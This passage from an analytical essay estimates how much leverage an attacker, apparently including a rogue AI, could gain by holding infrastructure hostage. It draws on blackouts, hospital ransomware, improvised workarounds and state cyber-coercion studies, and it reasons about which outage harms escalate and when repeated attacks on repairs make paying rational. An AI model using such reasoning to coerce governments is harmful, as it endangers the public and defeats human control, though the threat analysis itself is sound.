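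This is fairly weak evidence of a large toll. García-García and colleagues, using Spain's official mortality monitor, estimated 147 excess deaths over the same three days, but their range included zero. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou's estimate for Spain falls to 72, with a range from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more. These two researchers suggest that some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they would have without the outage.

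### Four days in Texas

The Texas blackout of February 2021 lasted much longer. In the early hours of 15 February, during a severe freeze, power plants across the state iced up or ran short of gas. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, cut off customers to prevent a total collapse. It had meant to rotate the cuts to keep them short, but some places lost power for days.

FERC and NERC's official investigation, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), found that ERCOT was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity, nearly half of its record winter demand, for more than two days. Temperatures stayed below freezing for more than six days, and some people had no power for four of them.

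The gas and electricity failures worsened each other because many power plants burned gas and many gas facilities needed electricity. The federal energy regulator, FERC (2021), attributed 21.5% of the fall in gas production to power losses at gas facilities. Freezing equipment and bad weather caused twice as much of the fall, so this feedback did not start the crisis.

Estimates of how many people lost power vary widely. The official investigation puts the number at more than 4.5 million, while *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand* puts it at roughly 12 million. A University of Houston survey suggests even more, since 69% of the Texans surveyed had lost power, for an average of 42 hours in total (Donald, 2021, *Winter Storm Uri 2021*).

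Texas's final count for the 2021 blackout was 246 deaths. Insurance Journal (2022) lists 161 from hypothermia, 19 from carbon monoxide and 10 from fires. Another 25 people died when an existing illness got worse, for example because they could not get dialysis or oxygen. The real toll was probably much higher. Ariel Karlinsky, an economist who studies excess mortality, estimated 814 excess deaths, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). Coroners may have recorded only a heart attack when a patient died after their medical equipment lost power, so the official count is most likely to miss deaths from interrupted care.

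The usual estimate of the cost is $80 billion to $130 billion, but it is unclear how much of this came from the blackout rather than the storm. Golding and Kumar, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, valued the lost electricity alone at $4.3 billion. Much of the remaining cost came from damage that restoring power could not repair, such as burst pipes.

### Why the Texas blackout killed more people

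Texas has far fewer people than Spain, but its blackout seems to have killed nearly five times as many people, partly because it lasted longer. If 69% of the state's 29 million people lost power for an average of 42 hours, the total was about 840 million person-hours. In mainland Spain, about 45 million people lost power for roughly ten hours each, or 450 million person-hours.

| | Spain, 2025 | Texas, 2021 |
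|---|---|---|
| Person-hours without power | About 450 million | About 840 million |
| Excess deaths | 167 | 814 |
| Excess deaths per million person-hours | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Texas therefore had nearly twice as many person-hours without power but almost five times as many excess deaths. The comparison is crude because the two studies used different methods and the Spanish estimate is very uncertain. But even 300 deaths, the top of the Spanish range, gives a lower death rate per person-hour than in Texas. If fewer Texans lost power than the survey suggests, the difference is larger.

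The obvious explanation is the cold. A heated house stays warm for some hours after the heating stops. In Texas, many homes had time to cool to dangerous temperatures, and some residents poisoned themselves with fumes while trying to keep warm. The Iberian blackout came in mild weather and ended the same night for most people.

The cold alone does not explain the Texas deaths. Karlinsky found no similar excess in neighbouring states that had bad weather but kept their power. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compared 231 Texas nursing homes that reported losing power or water with others in the state, and found that the death rate was 0.13 percentage points higher in the homes that reported a loss. Homes in harder-hit places might have had other problems too, but both groups went through the same storm.

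The two grids also had different problems to fix. Spain and Portugal had plenty of working power plants but had to reconnect them in a careful order. Texas had kept its grid running but did not have enough electricity, and its links to other grids could import only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts. A grid operator to the east of Texas imported nearly 13,000 megawatts at one point in the same storm and needed only brief power cuts.

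Attacks in Germany in 2026 show how much such spare capacity matters. At the start of September, saboteurs temporarily shut down one generating unit. Within hours, a second attack elsewhere took five more offline, with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts. The wider electricity supply remained stable, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026). Sabotage in Berlin that January did far more harm to the public, although it affected a much smaller area. About 45,000 households lost power in freezing weather, some of them for more than four days. The rest of the city still had electricity, so people could go somewhere warm, which would have been much harder in Texas.

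### Which predictions came true

Real blackouts have matched the German study's account of the early stages. The Iberian blackout quickly disrupted transport and communications. In Texas, 47% of people surveyed lost mobile phone service, about half lost running water, and three-quarters had trouble getting food, though icy roads and frozen pipes also contributed to these problems. Those who lost water went without it for an average of 52 hours, ten hours longer than the average power cut. Cities told more than 14 million people to boil their water.

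Neither blackout tested the prediction that medical care would collapse within a week. Puerto Rico came closer after Hurricane Maria in September 2017. A survey published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2018 found that, by the end of 2017, households had gone an average of 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile coverage. Respondents attributed about a third of the deaths they reported to interrupted medical care. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over six months, in a population of about 3.3 million.

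Puerto Rico's experience supports the warning that a long blackout kills many people and that lost medical care is a major reason. It gives less support to the study's claim that preventing "a collapse of all of society" would be nearly impossible, because hospitals and other services kept running in reduced form with generators and outside supplies. But a blackout across several German states would affect many more people at once, so help on the same scale might not be available.

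### When emergency calls fail

A telephone outage can kill within minutes, because someone whose heart has stopped cannot wait for service to return. On 8 July 2022 a faulty network update at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, cut off more than 12 million customers, most of them for about a day. Many could not reach 911, and debit card payments failed across the country because the national payment network depended on Rogers. Canadian media reported that a man in Hamilton, Ontario, repeatedly failed to reach 911 as his sister was dying, though it is impossible to know whether an ambulance would have saved her.

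Rogers also depended on its own network for the repair. A review for Canada's telecoms regulator found that staff had lost access to the tools they needed and took 14 hours to identify the cause.

A much narrower failure at the Australian company Optus may have killed more people. On 18 September 2025, a botched upgrade blocked 455 emergency calls over about 14 hours. Ordinary calls still worked, so Optus was slow to notice the problem. Early reports linked four deaths to the failure, but police later said it was unlikely to have contributed to one of them, because the caller quickly got through on another phone.

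The harm from a telephone outage should grow roughly in line with time, because a longer outage does not itself make emergencies more frequent. The harm should grow more slowly once people know to use another network or go straight to a hospital. In a blackout that stops every network, people may have no other phone to use, and there are also more fires, accidents and poisonings to report.

### What happens to patients when a hospital loses its computers

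The best evidence on hospitals comes from ransomware attacks. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, links 74 attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In the first week of an attack, the hospitals' emergency, inpatient and outpatient volumes fell by 17 to 25%, then recovered within two to three weeks.

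Deaths were harder to measure because a hospital under attack may send its sickest new patients elsewhere. The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, and compared their death rate with that of patients who had recently gone home. Patients still in hospital tend to be sicker even without an attack, so the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack and measured how much larger the difference was at the attacked hospitals.

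The attacks raised the chance of dying in hospital by 0.77 percentage points, or about 21%, compared with other hospitals in the same state, though this result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Compared with hospitals attacked later, the increase was 1.2 points, or 36%, which is about one extra death for every 80 patients. The published version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, uses these later victims as the control group, which makes sense because they are more likely to resemble the hospitals under attack. The abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprints in *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives an increase of 34 to 38%.

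The severity of the attack mattered. In the 31 cases where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, the working paper found an increase of 36 to 55%. But it found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, possibly because some patients who died in hospital would have died within weeks anyway. The study could also have missed a real increase, since deaths are rare and it covered only 74 attacks.

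Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients who went elsewhere, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths there. An attack on one hospital is therefore a poor guide to a single failure that disables every hospital in a region. Patients would have no working hospital nearby, and the death rate could rise much further.

The attack on Synnovis in June 2024 came closer to this, because several London hospitals and many family doctors relied on the company for blood tests. A ransomware gang called Qilin locked its systems and reportedly demanded $50 million, which Synnovis did not pay. The two hospital groups most affected postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, including operations. In 2025 one of them, King's College Hospital, confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing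 factors.

Hospitals postponed more than 800 of the operations in the first week, nearly half the total, although the disruption went on for months. They gradually found other laboratories and decided which patients needed tests most urgently. By contrast, only about 700 of the outpatient postponements came in the first week, so the hospitals seem to have protected urgent work partly by making less urgent patients wait.

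### Which harms speed up, and which level off?

These cases suggest that an outage becomes deadlier per hour when it uses up reserves that people cannot replace, such as the heat in a home or the fuel in a generator. A hospital with fuel for three days is in much more danger on the fourth. Similarly, a patient may survive one missed dialysis session but not several. Harm can also speed up when one failure prevents the repair of another, as happened with gas and electricity in Texas.

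| Harm | When it begins | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Failed emergency calls | Minutes | Roughly in line with time, then more slowly if people find another network |
| Cold homes | Hours to days | Faster than time while the freeze lasts |
| Lost water, food and medicines | Hours to a week | Faster than time once stocks run out, unless help arrives |
| Cyberattack on one hospital | At once | Levels off within weeks as neighbours take patients and staff adapt |
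| Cyberattack on a shared laboratory | At once | Cancelled operations level off, but delayed appointments build up |

Harms that grow faster the longer an outage lasts would be the most useful to a hostage-taker, but most of them take a day or more to become severe, and operators restored the Iberian grid sooner than that. To use these harms, an attacker would have to keep the power off for several days while engineers tried to restore it.

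Even then, giving in might come too late to prevent much of the harm. Many Texans still had no water after their power came back. Pharmacies would also need time to restock, and patients who had missed a week of care would still need treatment.

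## How do people keep going when digital systems fail?

When sociologists began visiting disaster areas in the early 1950s and interviewing survivors and officials, they mostly found people staying calm and helping one another, rather than the panic and looting that many people expect in a long outage. *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008), Enrico Quarantelli's review of more than half a century of this work, reports that the early researchers found little or no support for the ideas that people in disasters panic, loot, wait passively for help or abandon their duties. *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003), by the sociologist Kathleen Tierney, describes people's responses as "overwhelmingly adaptive and positive".

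People panic only in unusual circumstances, when they face a sudden threat to their lives in a small space, believe they can still get out, and see nobody who could help them. A nightclub fire can meet these conditions, but a failure of card payments almost never would. The drivers who rushed to buy petrol during the Colonial Pipeline shutdown were not panicking in this sense, because filling up early is reasonable for anyone who expects the pumps to run dry.

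This research is an imperfect guide to a hostage crisis. Most of the field studies took place in the United States after local disasters, such as tornadoes and floods, when other areas could still help. Disasters can be more divisive when people blame someone for them. Sociologists who studied Alaskan fishing towns after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill found years of conflict and distrust. An attacker's demands would also give people something to argue about. But many police officers and safety professionals believe that disasters cause mass panic, and a government that shared this belief might overestimate the harm of holding out and concede more than it needed to.

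### Ireland without banks

On 1 May 1970 an industrial dispute closed Ireland's main banks, which had 640 branches and held about 60% of the country's deposits. They reopened on 17 November and took until February 1971 to work through the backlog.

Meanwhile, people went on writing cheques on the closed banks. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016) reports that about ten million cheques, worth more than £3 billion, changed hands without clearing. Anyone who accepted one was making a loan without knowing when the banks would repay it. Shopkeepers and pub owners were well placed to take that risk because they knew their customers. "I deal only with my regulars," said one publican near Dublin, who was holding cheques for thousands of pounds.

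Cheques also kept cash moving. Shops took in more cash than they needed, while builders and manufacturers needed cash for wages, so shops cashed the firms' cheques. Krueger (2018), in *Money and Credit*, lists other things that helped. The public expected the closure and withdrew cash beforehand. Some smaller banks stayed open, and their deposits rose by 70%. British pounds were worth the same as Irish ones, and the amount circulating in Ireland rose from £5 million to about £40 million.

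The economy did not collapse, but the workaround took a lot of effort. Sixty percent of firms surveyed by Ireland's central bank had reassigned staff to make alternative financial arrangements. A builder with 10 employees told a reporter that he would otherwise have hired 20 more, and that he spent Wednesday to Friday each week finding the money for wages. Trading in non-government securities on the Dublin stock exchange fell by about a third.

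Economists disagree about how much damage the closures did. The classic study is Antoin Murphy's *Money in an Economy without Banks* (1978), but later writers differ on what Murphy found. Norman and Zimmerman report no evidence of harm to retail sales in 1970. Krueger reports significant falls in two of seven months, while Horgan, Kenny and Lennard say in *Banks and the Economy* (2026) that sales dropped significantly during the Irish bank strikes. Krueger's account is the most specific and lies between the other two.

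Horgan and colleagues examined an earlier Irish bank closure, which lasted three months in 1966. National output grew by only 0.8% that year, compared with official forecasts of 3.5% and 3.8%. A British seamen's strike overlapped with the closure, but Irish exports beat the forecasts, so the strike probably does not explain most of the shortfall. Retail sales fell in May and June but recovered in July, while the banks were still closed, which suggests that people were learning to manage. Horgan and colleagues object to the popular story that Ireland "survived" without banks because survival is a low standard for an economy that had been growing quickly.

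Krueger's main argument is that the cheques could not have gone on working for much longer. Everyone was piling up other people's cheques while writing more of their own. In simplified form, a shop could meet its debts when the banks reopened if

(1 − u)R + B ≥ W

Here R is the value of the cheques a shop had received, u is the share of them that would bounce, and W is the value of the cheques it had written. B is everything else it could draw on, including cash, bank deposits and an overdraft. Suppose the shop had £1,000 to draw on, and received and wrote £2,000 of cheques each month. After one month it could cope if half the cheques it held bounced, but after six months it could not cope if more than about 8% did.

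Shopkeepers seem to have noticed the risk. About 60% of those surveyed would have kept accepting cheques only for a limited time or were unsure how long they would have continued. Some cheques did bounce, and people remembered this when the banks closed again in 1976. A banner in one pub read, "When the banks start serving booze, we will start cashing cheques."

### Running the grid and factories by hand

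On 23 December 2015, hackers working for the Russian state cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA. The hackers also wiped some of the companies' computers, apparently to slow repairs.

Staff went to the substations, switched the equipment to manual control and reconnected the power. The security training organisation SANS reported that everyone had electricity again within three to six hours, although the control computers were still infected. The computers took much longer to repair, and all three companies were still working under constraints when CISA published its account about two months later. SANS warned that companies that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their grids manually.

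Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, had to keep its factories running without its usual computers after ransomware locked them on 19 March 2019. Executives decided at their first emergency meeting not to pay. In Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, Torstein Gimnes Are, who was in charge of information security, explains that a key might have unlocked the files, but the company would still have had to rebuild its network to be sure the attackers were gone. The attackers had limited leverage because paying would have avoided only a small part of the loss.

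Most of Hydro's machines still worked, but staff could not see what customers had ordered. They searched waste-paper baskets for printed customer data and asked customers to text their orders. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes how the manager at one plant set up old computers from a storeroom to print order forms, and sales staff put on safety gear to carry them to the factory floor. A Belgian plant was largely unaffected because its sales manager, who distrusted the computer system, had printed all the orders every Monday.

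Some machines at Hydro were so automated that no current employee had ever run them by hand, so retired workers came back to help, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. Halvor Molland, a Hydro executive, thought newspapers exaggerated when they said pensioners had saved the company.

Within a week, production was normal in four of Hydro's five divisions, though two of them needed more manual work than usual. The fifth, which makes shaped aluminium parts, was much harder hit. Hydro estimated that the first week cost 300 million to 350 million kroner, and later put the total at about 800 million, or roughly $90 million. The first week accounted for about 40% of the cost, although most of the group went without its usual computers for six to eight weeks. Manual work and the gradual repair of the computers evidently reduced the losses a great deal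 after then.

### Kyivstar's customers switch networks

On 12 December 2023, hackers disabled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, disrupting service for about 24 million users. They had wiped thousands of its virtual servers, according to an official quoted in The Moscow Times (2024). Kyivstar restored voice calls across the country in two days and all services by 20 December.

During the previous winter's blackouts, Ukraine's mobile operators had agreed to let customers use one another's networks when masts failed. But The Record reports that this fallback did not work for Kyivstar's customers on the first day, probably because the fault was in the centre of the network, not the masts. The next day, the authorities formally blocked the arrangement so that Kyivstar's customers would not overload the other operators, as UNN's *Kyivstar subscribers blocked access to national roaming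 to avoid overloading other networks* explains.

Customers worked around the outage by signing up with Kyivstar's rivals. Demand for electronic SIM cards from one rival, lifecell, rose tenfold. Another, Vodafone, kept all its services running even though its load rose by up to 30% in some regions, according to NV's *Vodafone, Lifecell report network issues after Kyivstar cyberattack* (2023).

The attack's most dangerous effect was to silence the air-raid alert system in several towns near Kyiv. Ukrinform's *Air raid alert system disabled after cyberattack on Kyivstar telecom operator* reports that the regional government sent police and emergency workers to give warnings by loudspeaker. About 75 other places had partial failures, but a second warning system still worked there.

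Kyivstar's parent company expected offers to compensate customers to reduce its revenue by about $95 million, according to TelecomTV's *Kyivstar completes preliminary assessment of the financial impact of the cyberattack*. That is close to Hydro's loss, but it excludes any losses the outage caused customers.

### Iran's internet shutdowns

Iran's government has repeatedly cut its population off from the global internet. In November 2019, during protests over petrol prices, connectivity fell to about 5% of its usual level, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks, and most people were offline for about a week. The government imposed further shutdowns in June 2025, during a war with Israel; in January 2026, during mass protests; and again when the war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026.

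Iran has a domestic network, planned as a fallback, that can keep banks and government services running when foreign connections are down. It mostly serves the institutions the government wants to protect, and does little for a shop that sells through Instagram or a company with foreign customers. Some Iranians got back online through smuggled terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service, but in January 2026 the authorities jammed its signals and confiscated terminals.

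Unlike the attackers in Ukraine and Norway, Iran's government could therefore keep the outage going and act against the fallback. It also had police who could search homes for satellite dishes. A rogue AI that controlled only computers would find that harder.

### What made improvisation possible

In the other four cases, people found a workaround long before anyone had finished the repair.

| Case | First workaround | Full recovery |
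|---|---|---|
| Irish banks, 1970 | At once | About 9 months |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | 3 to 6 hours | At least 2 months |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | First days | More than 6 weeks |
| Kyivstar, 2023 | Within a day | 8 days |

These workarounds relied on people who knew what the failed system normally tracked. An Irish publican could judge a customer's credit without a bank statement, and Ukrainian electricians knew how to operate a substation without instructions from a control room. Irish shopkeepers also trusted the banks to reopen with everyone's deposits intact, which made cheques worth holding. Norman and Zimmerman doubt that people would accept cheques so readily in a country where the banks might be bankrupt.

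Workarounds also needed more labour. Hydro's sales staff had no computers to work on, so the company could use them as messengers, and Irish firms paid for overtime. Older equipment helped because people could operate it without the network. Ukraine's substations still had manual controls, and Hydro had stored computers that were not connected when the ransomware struck.

Finally, help came from places where systems still worked. Microsoft sent specialists to Hydro's offices in Oslo and to a plant in Hungary, where one stayed for three weeks. When Russian hackers disrupted the Viasat satellite network at the start of the 2022 invasion, Ukraine turned to Starlink instead of waiting for thousands of replacement modems. The first terminals arrived four days after the attack, according to *Russian Cyber Onslaught was Blunted by Ukrainian Cyber Resilience, not Merely Security* (2024), and tens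 of thousands followed.

### Where improvisation runs out

These cases probably make workarounds look more successful than they usually are, because people are more likely to write about the ones that succeed. Even the successful ones depended heavily on effort that few people could keep up. The plant manager who set up Hydro's old computers lived at the plant for the first week and napped on an office couch. Staff can do this for a week, but a company that needed it for six months would have to hire and train more people. Tired workers running heavy machinery by hand are also more likely to get hurt.

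Manual skills also disappear as the workers who have them retire. Colonial Pipeline had the same problem as Hydro, since many of the people who had once run its pipeline by hand had left. Retired workers can fill the gap for some years, but eventually nobody will remember the old methods. Hydro concluded that it had removed a few too many buttons and that it made sense to restore some manual controls.

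Many fallbacks are themselves digital. Hydro photographed handwritten signs telling staff not to switch on their computers, and texted the pictures to managers around the world. It also set up WhatsApp groups, as Maersk's staff had done in 2017. Neither company could have coordinated its response so easily if the phone networks had failed too. A Kyivstar customer likewise needed some other internet connection to order an electronic SIM card from a rival.

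Fewer people now keep cash at home or have a chequebook, so a country that lost electronic payments today would start with much less of the cash and cheques that kept Ireland going.

The most serious limit is that improvisation usually needs somebody who is unaffected. Suppose that a fraction x of the similar companies in a market fail and all their customers move to the rest. The load on each remaining company then rises by x/(1 − x). It rises by a third if a quarter of the market fails, doubles if half fails, and quadruples if three-quarters fail. In practice, some customers would wait, but the remaining companies could also collapse under the extra load. A common-mode failure is therefore harder to improvise around than the failure of one large company. If every Irish bank had closed and British money had stopped arriving, people would have had to rely much more on cheques.

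### When the attacker strikes again

The attackers in these cases did little to stop the repairs. In Ukraine in 2015, they wiped computers but could not prevent workers from operating the substations. Hydro's staff knew during the rebuild that the intruders still had access, so the company withheld some information from the public. There is no sign of a second attack.

The Kyivstar outage came closest to a sustained fight between attackers and repairers. Illia Vitiuk, who headed the cybersecurity department of Ukraine's security service (SSU), said the hackers tried several times to do more damage during the repair, hoping to keep people disconnected for as long as possible. The SSU said its specialists helped repel them. Vitiuk added that other operators might not have withstood a prolonged overload. The SSU was describing its own success, so some caution is reasonable, but the warning about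 overload fits the decision to block Kyivstar's customers from roaming on other networks.

A persistent adversary would be harder to deal with because each repair might fail. Staff would have to check every machine before reconnecting it, and some might hesitate to restore a service that the attacker could use again. The attacker could also watch which fallbacks people chose and disrupt the digital ones. Cash, paper orders and manual switches would be harder to disrupt, but they usually restore less of the service and wear people out sooner.

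In the earlier example of an outage that costs $100 million a day, a target that could repair its systems in 4 days had no reason to pay. Suppose the attacker has an even chance of undoing each four-day repair just as it ends. The expected repair time doubles to 8 days, so if complying would restore service in 2 days, it would save $600 million. If there is an even chance that the attacker keeps its word, the expected saving is $300 million. Subtracting $150 million for the harm from showing that extortion works, the target would now pay up to $150 million.

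But repeated attacks would also give the target reason to doubt that the attacker would ever stop. If the target put the chance of the attacker keeping its word at only 0.2, the expected saving would fall to $120 million, and the target would again have no reason to pay.

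## Have states won concessions through cyberattacks?

A government can keep attacking for years, longer than a criminal gang can, and a victim that wants to retaliate has to worry about the government's army as well as its hackers. If control over other people's computers gives leverage, states should have won the most concessions, but researchers have found only about a dozen.

### A dozen concessions in two decades

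The best-known count comes from *Cyber Strategy*, a 2018 book by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness. They examined 192 cyber exchanges between rival states and found that 11 (5.7%) led to an observable concession.

The dataset covers only states with an ongoing rivalry, such as the United States and Russia, and excludes criminals. One entry may include thousands of intrusions from the same operation. The researchers use public information. For the 2022 version, they collected a news article and a technical report on each incident, then checked that they had applied the same standards throughout, according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. The target's response has to visibly match what the attacker wanted to count as a concession, but it can be temporary.

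*The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) counted 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. More than half (148) were espionage. Another 89 were disruptions, such as defacing a website, and only 35 tried to damage or destroy the target's systems.

| Count | Operations | Share with a concession | Number of concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyber Strategy*, 2018 | 192 | 5.7% | 11 |
| Valeriano and Jensen, 2019 | 272 | 4% | 11 |
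| Dataset version 2.0, 2022 | 433 | 2.8% | 12 |

The share fell because the researchers kept finding more operations but hardly any more concessions. Valeriano and Jensen report that all 11 operations that won concessions also involved other pressure, such as negotiations, sanctions or military threats. Most were part of long American campaigns against foreign spies, usually Chinese or Russian. For example, the United States retaliated covertly against Chinese hackers while pursuing a 2015 agreement to limit economic hacking.

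### Most operations made no demand

Newsome's 2018 review, also titled *Cyber Strategy*, calls the 5.7% figure misleading because most of the operations were never meant to change the target's behaviour. A spy stealing a weapon design, for example, is trying to go unnoticed, not to win a concession. The book makes much the same point in its theory, but Newsome complains that it does not repeat the point where it gives the figure.

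The objection is sound, and it could make a large difference. If only a fraction d of the operations came with a demand, and all the concessions came from those, the success rate of real attempts at coercion would be

0.057 / d

Demands succeeded 23% of the time if a quarter of the operations made one, and 57% of the time if a tenth did. Because the 5.7% includes operations that made no demand, it can't be compared with Sechser's 41%, which covers only explicit military threats, or used as the chance that an AI's demand would succeed. The count may also miss concessions, because a government that gave in to hackers would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

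But if demands were rare, that is informative too. Governments that could break into each other's computers mostly used the access to spy and seldom tried to bargain with it.

### Hacking in wartime

Concessions are easier to identify in a war, because each side clearly wants the other to stop fighting. Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, compared the timing of 1,841 cyberattacks with that of 26,289 military operations in Ukraine between 2013 and 2016. Successful coercion should have reduced the other side's violence shortly after a burst of cyberattacks, but the attacks had little or no effect on the fighting. Data from Syria's civil war, covering 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence, gave a similar result.

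The hackers on both sides in Ukraine struggled even to respond to events on the battlefield. This is good evidence that minor attacks do not compel armies. But most of the attacks were minor, such as flooding a website with traffic, and few commanders would stop shelling a town because a website was down. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a long blackout might achieve.

Russia has also attacked more important civilian services in Ukraine. *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach* (Wilde, 2024) compares this campaign with the bombing of cities. The political scientist Robert Pape examined more than thirty air campaigns in *Bombing to Win* (1996) and concluded that coercion "hardly ever succeeds by raising costs and risks to civilians". Bombing usually made people more angry than afraid. According to *Applying Robert A. Pape's Denial Strategy to Computer Warfare*, Pape found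 that bombing worked better when it limited what the enemy's army could do, for example by cutting off its supplies.

Wilde sees the same pattern in Ukraine, where the attacks hardened public resolve and brought in more Western help. In surveys in the United States, Britain and Israel, cyberattacks on civilian services provoked more anger than anxiety and did not reduce voters' trust in the state to protect them. Wilde points out that Russian military intelligence gave up long-standing access to Kyivstar, the mobile operator, for an outage that lasted only days.

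If bombing rarely makes a country give in, computer outages seem even less likely to. But bombing campaigns often came with enormous demands, such as surrender or the loss of territory, so D in the earlier formula was larger than almost any S. A smaller demand might succeed with much less harm. Ukraine is also an unusual test because people already living with missile attacks may hardly notice the added harm from hacking.

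Other kinds of pressure often fail too. Lonergan and Poznansky (2023), in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, cite sanctions on North Korea and American bombing in Vietnam. They argue that leaders often choose a cyberattack because they want to do something without risking a war, not because they expect it to work. A target that recognises this has less reason to take the threat seriously.

### Why targets hold out

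*The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017) applies four conditions from older research on coercion to hacking. Passchier (2020) lists them as costs and benefits, credibility, communication and reassurance. These four conditions closely match Schelling's, and cyberattacks meet them poorly.

States usually hide their part in an attack to avoid retaliation, which makes it harder to communicate demands. Kostyuk and Zhukov note that a target unsure who attacked it can't be sure what would satisfy the attacker. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues that the problem of identifying attackers is exaggerated. That seems right for coercion, since a specific demand usually reveals who is making it. Secrecy therefore probably explains why states make so few demands better than it explains why those demands fail.

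It is also hard to make a cyber threat credible without helping the target prepare for it. The attack often does too little harm to force a concession, since engineers can repair most of the damage. A threat can also be aimed at something the target doesn't value enough. Gomez, writing for the Elcano Royal Institute, argues that threatening the banks would do little to sway a government that cares mainly about controlling what people say online.

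Gomez's point about reassurance is specific to hacking. States spy on each other all the time, and spying tools look much like sabotage tools. A government that made a concession and then found foreign software in its networks might conclude that the other side had broken its promise.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* offers a more general explanation. Hackers have to work through systems that other people designed, and they usually have to stay hidden. Maschmeyer argues that this forces a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effects and the attacker's control over them. Hurrying leads to mistakes, reaching more computers makes discovery more likely, and keeping the effects within limits takes longer preparation.

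Two attacks by the same Russian unit in 2017 illustrate the trade-off. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine. Four months later the unit released a similar program called BadRabbit, which it had taken more care to contain.

| | NotPetya, June 2017 | BadRabbit, October 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Development time | 6 months | 12 months |
| Reach | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone | About 200 targets |
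| Control over the spread | Little | Much more |
| Could the attackers undo it? | No | Yes |
| Effect on Ukraine | Cut GDP by about 0.5% | Brief disruption |

Neither attack changed Ukraine's policy of moving closer to the European Union. It is unclear whether either was meant to, and observers have interpreted NotPetya as everything from a warning to foreign investors to an attempt to weaken trust in public institutions. Maschmeyer takes this range of interpretations as a sign that any message was too vague to work.

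The trade-off is especially hard on extortionists because they need both intensity and control. Intensity raises S, the loss that compliance would avoid. Control raises q, because an attacker cannot keep a promise to stop something it does not control. NotPetya was intense but uncontrolled, so its makers could not have sold a remedy. BadRabbit's makers could have sold one, but very few people needed it. An attacker that wants both intensity and control has to prepare slowly, which gives the target more time to discover the operation.

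In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) accepts the trade-off but points out that it also applies to bombing raids and most other military operations. Healey doubts that it limits hacking as much as Maschmeyer claims, partly because some attacks reach many victims through one supplier. In the SolarWinds operation, discovered in 2020, Russian spies gained access to 18,000 organisations through one software company, though they used that access at only a little over a hundred. States' restraint may also partly explain why hacking has achieved little. Valeriano and Jensen's figures fit this, since only a third of the 272 operations drew a cyber response within a year, and most responses were mild.

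In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. A hostage-taker's goals would usually be both important and urgent.

### Did North Korea coerce Sony?

The strongest example of cyber coercion is North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. *On Cyber Coercion* (Sharp, 2017) uses it to argue that hacking can work by harming the target and destabilising its leaders until giving in hurts less than holding out.

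In June 2014 North Korea threatened "merciless" retaliation over *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to assassinate Kim Jong Un. In November hackers disabled much of the studio's network, and over the next few weeks they published private emails, salaries and unreleased films. They told Sony not to release the comedy. On 16 December they threatened violence against cinemas that showed it, and the largest American chains dropped the film. Sony cancelled the Christmas release the next day.

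On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea, and President Obama said Sony had made a mistake. Four days later Sony reversed its decision and released the film online and in a few hundred cinemas, far fewer than it had planned.

Sharp counts this as a good result for North Korea. Fewer people saw the film, Sony suffered $80 million of damage and a top executive stepped down, while North Korea faced only new, mostly symbolic sanctions. *Cyber Strategy* coded it as a failure because the outcome was not what North Korea had intended. Newsome disagrees, since the distributors and Sony gave in and other producers became more cautious. Another company, for example, abandoned a thriller set in North Korea.

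The Sony hack seems best described as a partial success. North Korea got everything it had asked for, but only for six days, and about 2 million people later watched the film online. The cinemas had not been hacked, and they withdrew after a threat of physical violence. The earlier attack may have made that threat more frightening, but the case does not show that hacking alone would have made Sony cancel the film.

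The demand was also small. A studio can give up one comedy without endangering itself, and most of the harm from showing that such threats work falls on other film-makers. Sharp accepts that Sony was a weak target but calls this irrelevant, because a strong state could use the same approach against any weaker opponent. Yet Sony's weakness matters a great deal when judging whether a government would give in.

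### Estonia and Albania

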